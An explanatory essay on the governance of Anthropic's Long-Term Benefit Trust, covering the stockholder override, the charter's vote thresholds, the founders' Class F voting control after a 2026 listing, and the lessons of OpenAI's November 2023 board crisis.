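When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it disclosed that stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority of their votes supported it. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and explained that the Trust was an experiment, and that few companies would get such an experiment right on the first try. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained board seats, but the announcement gave no figures. Five months later, Amodei described the Trust at Stanford without mentioning the failsafe.

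### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized the failsafe in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, shortly before the Trust elected its first director in May 2024. His argument had four premises:

- Stockholders can override the Trust.
- Anthropic had not said how many votes they would need.
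- Some stockholders can also enforce the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the Trust.
- Anthropic would probably have published the terms if they were strong.

He concluded that the trustees might lose their powers as soon as they did something stockholders disliked. Even the threat of a stockholder vote could be enough to deter the trustees. He objected that outsiders could not tell how much power the Trust had, but he did not argue that it should be beyond anyone's control.

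Nobody disputes that the override exists. In October 2023, the lawyers who drafted the Trust confirmed it on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and said it protects stockholders' interests.

In mid-2024 Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware, which answered part of the question about thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published by AI Lab Watch, quotes the stockholder votes the charter required to change the Trust's provisions. Stockholders could approve a change either group by group or with a single large majority of all voting shares.

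| Period | Founders' voting common stock | Series A investors | Other voting preferred stock | Or all voting shares together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | Majority | Majority | Majority | 75% |
| From November 2025 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

These rules protected the Trust better than Stein-Perlman had feared. Investors could not use the group-by-group method if the founders objected, and the alternative required 85% of all votes. A change also needed approval from three-quarters of the board, which means six directors on a full board of seven. The Trust would have elected at least three of those six. Stein-Perlman had also worried that Amazon and Google might control many votes, but Anthropic's general counsel told TIME in 2024 that neither company owned voting shares.

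But the 85% figure may not be the threshold for the failsafe. The charter required board approval, while Anthropic's 2023 description of the failsafe mentioned only stockholders. Stein-Perlman suspected that the failsafe was in the Trust Agreement instead. loops came to the same conclusion about the charter in force in early October 2026, which gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust. The Trust Agreement was still private then.

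The premise about enforcement is less alarming than it seems. The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. One reply to the AI Lab Watch post explained that somebody must therefore have the right to hold the trustees to that aim. Stein-Perlman later wrote that he had heard this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. The power to enforce the Trust does give stockholders some leverage, because the trustees must see that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests with its other duties, and investors could accuse them of ignoring profit.

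Stein-Perlman's inference from secrecy is the weakest of the four. In another reply, a commenter suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms, since investors who had watched the turmoil at OpenAI in 2023 might fear a repeat. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic sometimes boasts of the Trust's independence. But a company can do that in general terms and still keep quiet about details that would worry investors. He found no major problem in the charter and called this "a small positive update." Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not check how secure the Trust was during most of the years in which Amodei was citing it.

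### The argument for a kill switch

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, agree with Stein-Perlman that the override restrains the trustees, but they think it should. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they call the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians" and the override a "kill switch." They worry that guardians who answer to nobody can harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time.

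Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, against the directors' wishes.

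A kill switch makes such a fight less likely because the guardians know they could lose their positions. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said he would expect the guardians to back off if investors really disliked their plans. They can push the company in a certain direction, he said, "but they can't go too far."

That supports much of Stein-Perlman's point. If trustees retreat whenever enough investors object, they can protect safety only at a cost those investors will accept. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. But they don't expect investors to use it when humanity is actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

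This is reassuring if the danger is obvious. But if a model's test results are ambiguous, the trustees and investors may disagree about whether it is dangerous, and the investors will have money at stake.

Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before the terms of the listing were known. They estimated that each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic, or about 13% together. Founders willing to give up profit could make it harder for other investors to end the Trust, but Fried and Reiter assumed a listing would dilute the founders' stakes and weaken this protection. Instead, the listing gave the founders a majority of general stockholder votes.

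### Who holds the votes since the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares. That was one of five classes of common stock, and the only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The prospectus describes their votes as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
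|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General stockholder matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | The Founder LLC | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |

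The co-founders organized the Founder LLC to hold the single Class F share. The share pays its holder nothing. Its voting power is a fixed percentage, so Anthropic cannot dilute it by selling more Class A stock. The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story.

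Anthropic lists the seven co-founders as the LLC's initial members on the prospectus's cover page but does not explain there how they decide the LLC's vote. Under a simple majority, four founders would control the 50.1%, so Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two of the others to join them. If decisions had to be unanimous, any one founder could block them.

The Class F share carries no vote on the directors the Trust elects, so the founders cannot simply replace them. But after reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. His summary does not give the votes required. They might do this by changing or ending the Trust, if that is among the limited matters on which Class E stockholders can vote.

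The founders might also be able to overrule the Trust without changing it, by using the one Trust seat that the nominating committee can refer to employees. If the employees chose someone the founders preferred, the founders would have four friendly directors to the Trust's three. If the employees left the seat empty, the board could split three to three, and the chief executive could break the tie if that power survived the listing.

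Both possibilities fit Mowshowitz's reading, and in both the employees decide the outcome. He also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the founders' advantage may be temporary.

### Two disputes over a delayed model

Suppose the Trust's directors vote to delay a profitable model for a year. Outside investors want to end the Trust over the decision, but the founders support the delay.

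Before the listing, the investors would have had some chance of overruling the Trust. If the failsafe required 85% of the votes, the founders and their allies needed slightly more than 15% to block it. The founders owned 13% of the company, and their share of the votes was probably larger because some investors held nonvoting stock. After the listing, outside investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot form a simple majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. They can sell their shares, but that does not remove a trustee.

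Now suppose the founders want to release the model and end the Trust, while the outside investors side with the trustees because they fear the liability. The founders can outvote the investors on ordinary matters, but 50.1% is not a supermajority. If ending the Trust took 85% of the general vote, the founders would need about 70% of all the other votes:

(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70%

The investors could then save the Trust. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders could turn to the employees instead, and the investors' opposition would not matter.

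### Protection from investors or dependence on founders

Popular AI pointed out that the new arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it also concentrates authority in a small group.

Because of the founders' vote, an activist fund cannot buy enough stock to elect its own directors, and a hostile bidder cannot win a stockholder vote the founders oppose. Anthropic's directors could already weigh the public interest against a very high bid like Musk's for Twitter, the case Gadinis raised, and now the founders could also vote such a bid down. According to loops, the charter had also dropped an investor protection by October 2026. Earlier versions required either 61% of directors or the preferred investors' director to approve certain matters, so four Trust appointees out of seven, or 57%, could not have passed them alone.

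Even with this defense, Anthropic needs money, and investors who cannot outvote the founders can still refuse to finance the next model. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, wrote after the OpenAI crisis that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need such large investments.

The structure is more worrying when the trustees disagree with the founders. The founders can now defend the Trust against investors or, with employees' help, overrule it. Unlike the trustees, they also have a lot of money at stake, about $7 billion each even at the February 2026 valuation.

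Amodei's position shows how closely the two sides are connected. She belongs to the Founder LLC, chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Fried and Reiter listed her among the four directors the Trust had appointed as of April 2026 and put Liddell in a stockholder seat, while loops listed Liddell as the Trust appointee and Amodei in the stockholder seat. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust's first board majority included one of the executives it was meant to check.

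She and the other founders may never misuse their votes. They chose to create the Trust when nobody required it, and they may defend it against investors for years. But executives feel the customer pressure that Amodei described in 2026 before stockholders do. The Trust is needed mainly if the founders give in to that pressure, and the trustees would then have to oppose people who may be able to overrule them. Frazier's gamble on the character of five trustees therefore also depends on the character of the seven founders.

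### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's directors had more formal power in November 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have ever had. They had full control of the company, and investors had no formal way to overrule them. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, apparently in part because they thought he was putting products ahead of safety. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, learned of the decision minutes beforehand.

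Investors and senior managers pressed the board to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission." On November 19 the board appointed another interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal. The board gave in on November 22, and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to leave.

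Readers of the AI Lab Watch post argued about whether this meant that OpenAI's board had been powerless. One said it hadn't been, because political constraints on a power don't eliminate it, and because prediction markets often put Altman's chance of a quick return below 50%. Another replied that the odds only reflected how little traders knew. The board may have had no realistic way to win, even if nobody outside could see that then.

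Anthropic's trustees could face a similar fight if their directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a dangerous release. The company's employees might side with the trustees, especially if, as Daniela Amodei has suggested, they joined because of its mission. But many of them have reason to care about the share price. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will put profit ahead of a social mission. At OpenAI, executives and employees had to threaten to leave to reverse the board's decision. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could reverse such a decision by voting.

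The trustees would have informal power too. Bernanke and his colleagues could resign and explain why, and customers, regulators and Anthropic's own researchers would hear them. That might make the founders hesitate to overrule the Trust, but it would work only if the trustees were willing to give up their positions and to speak out before the model was in use.
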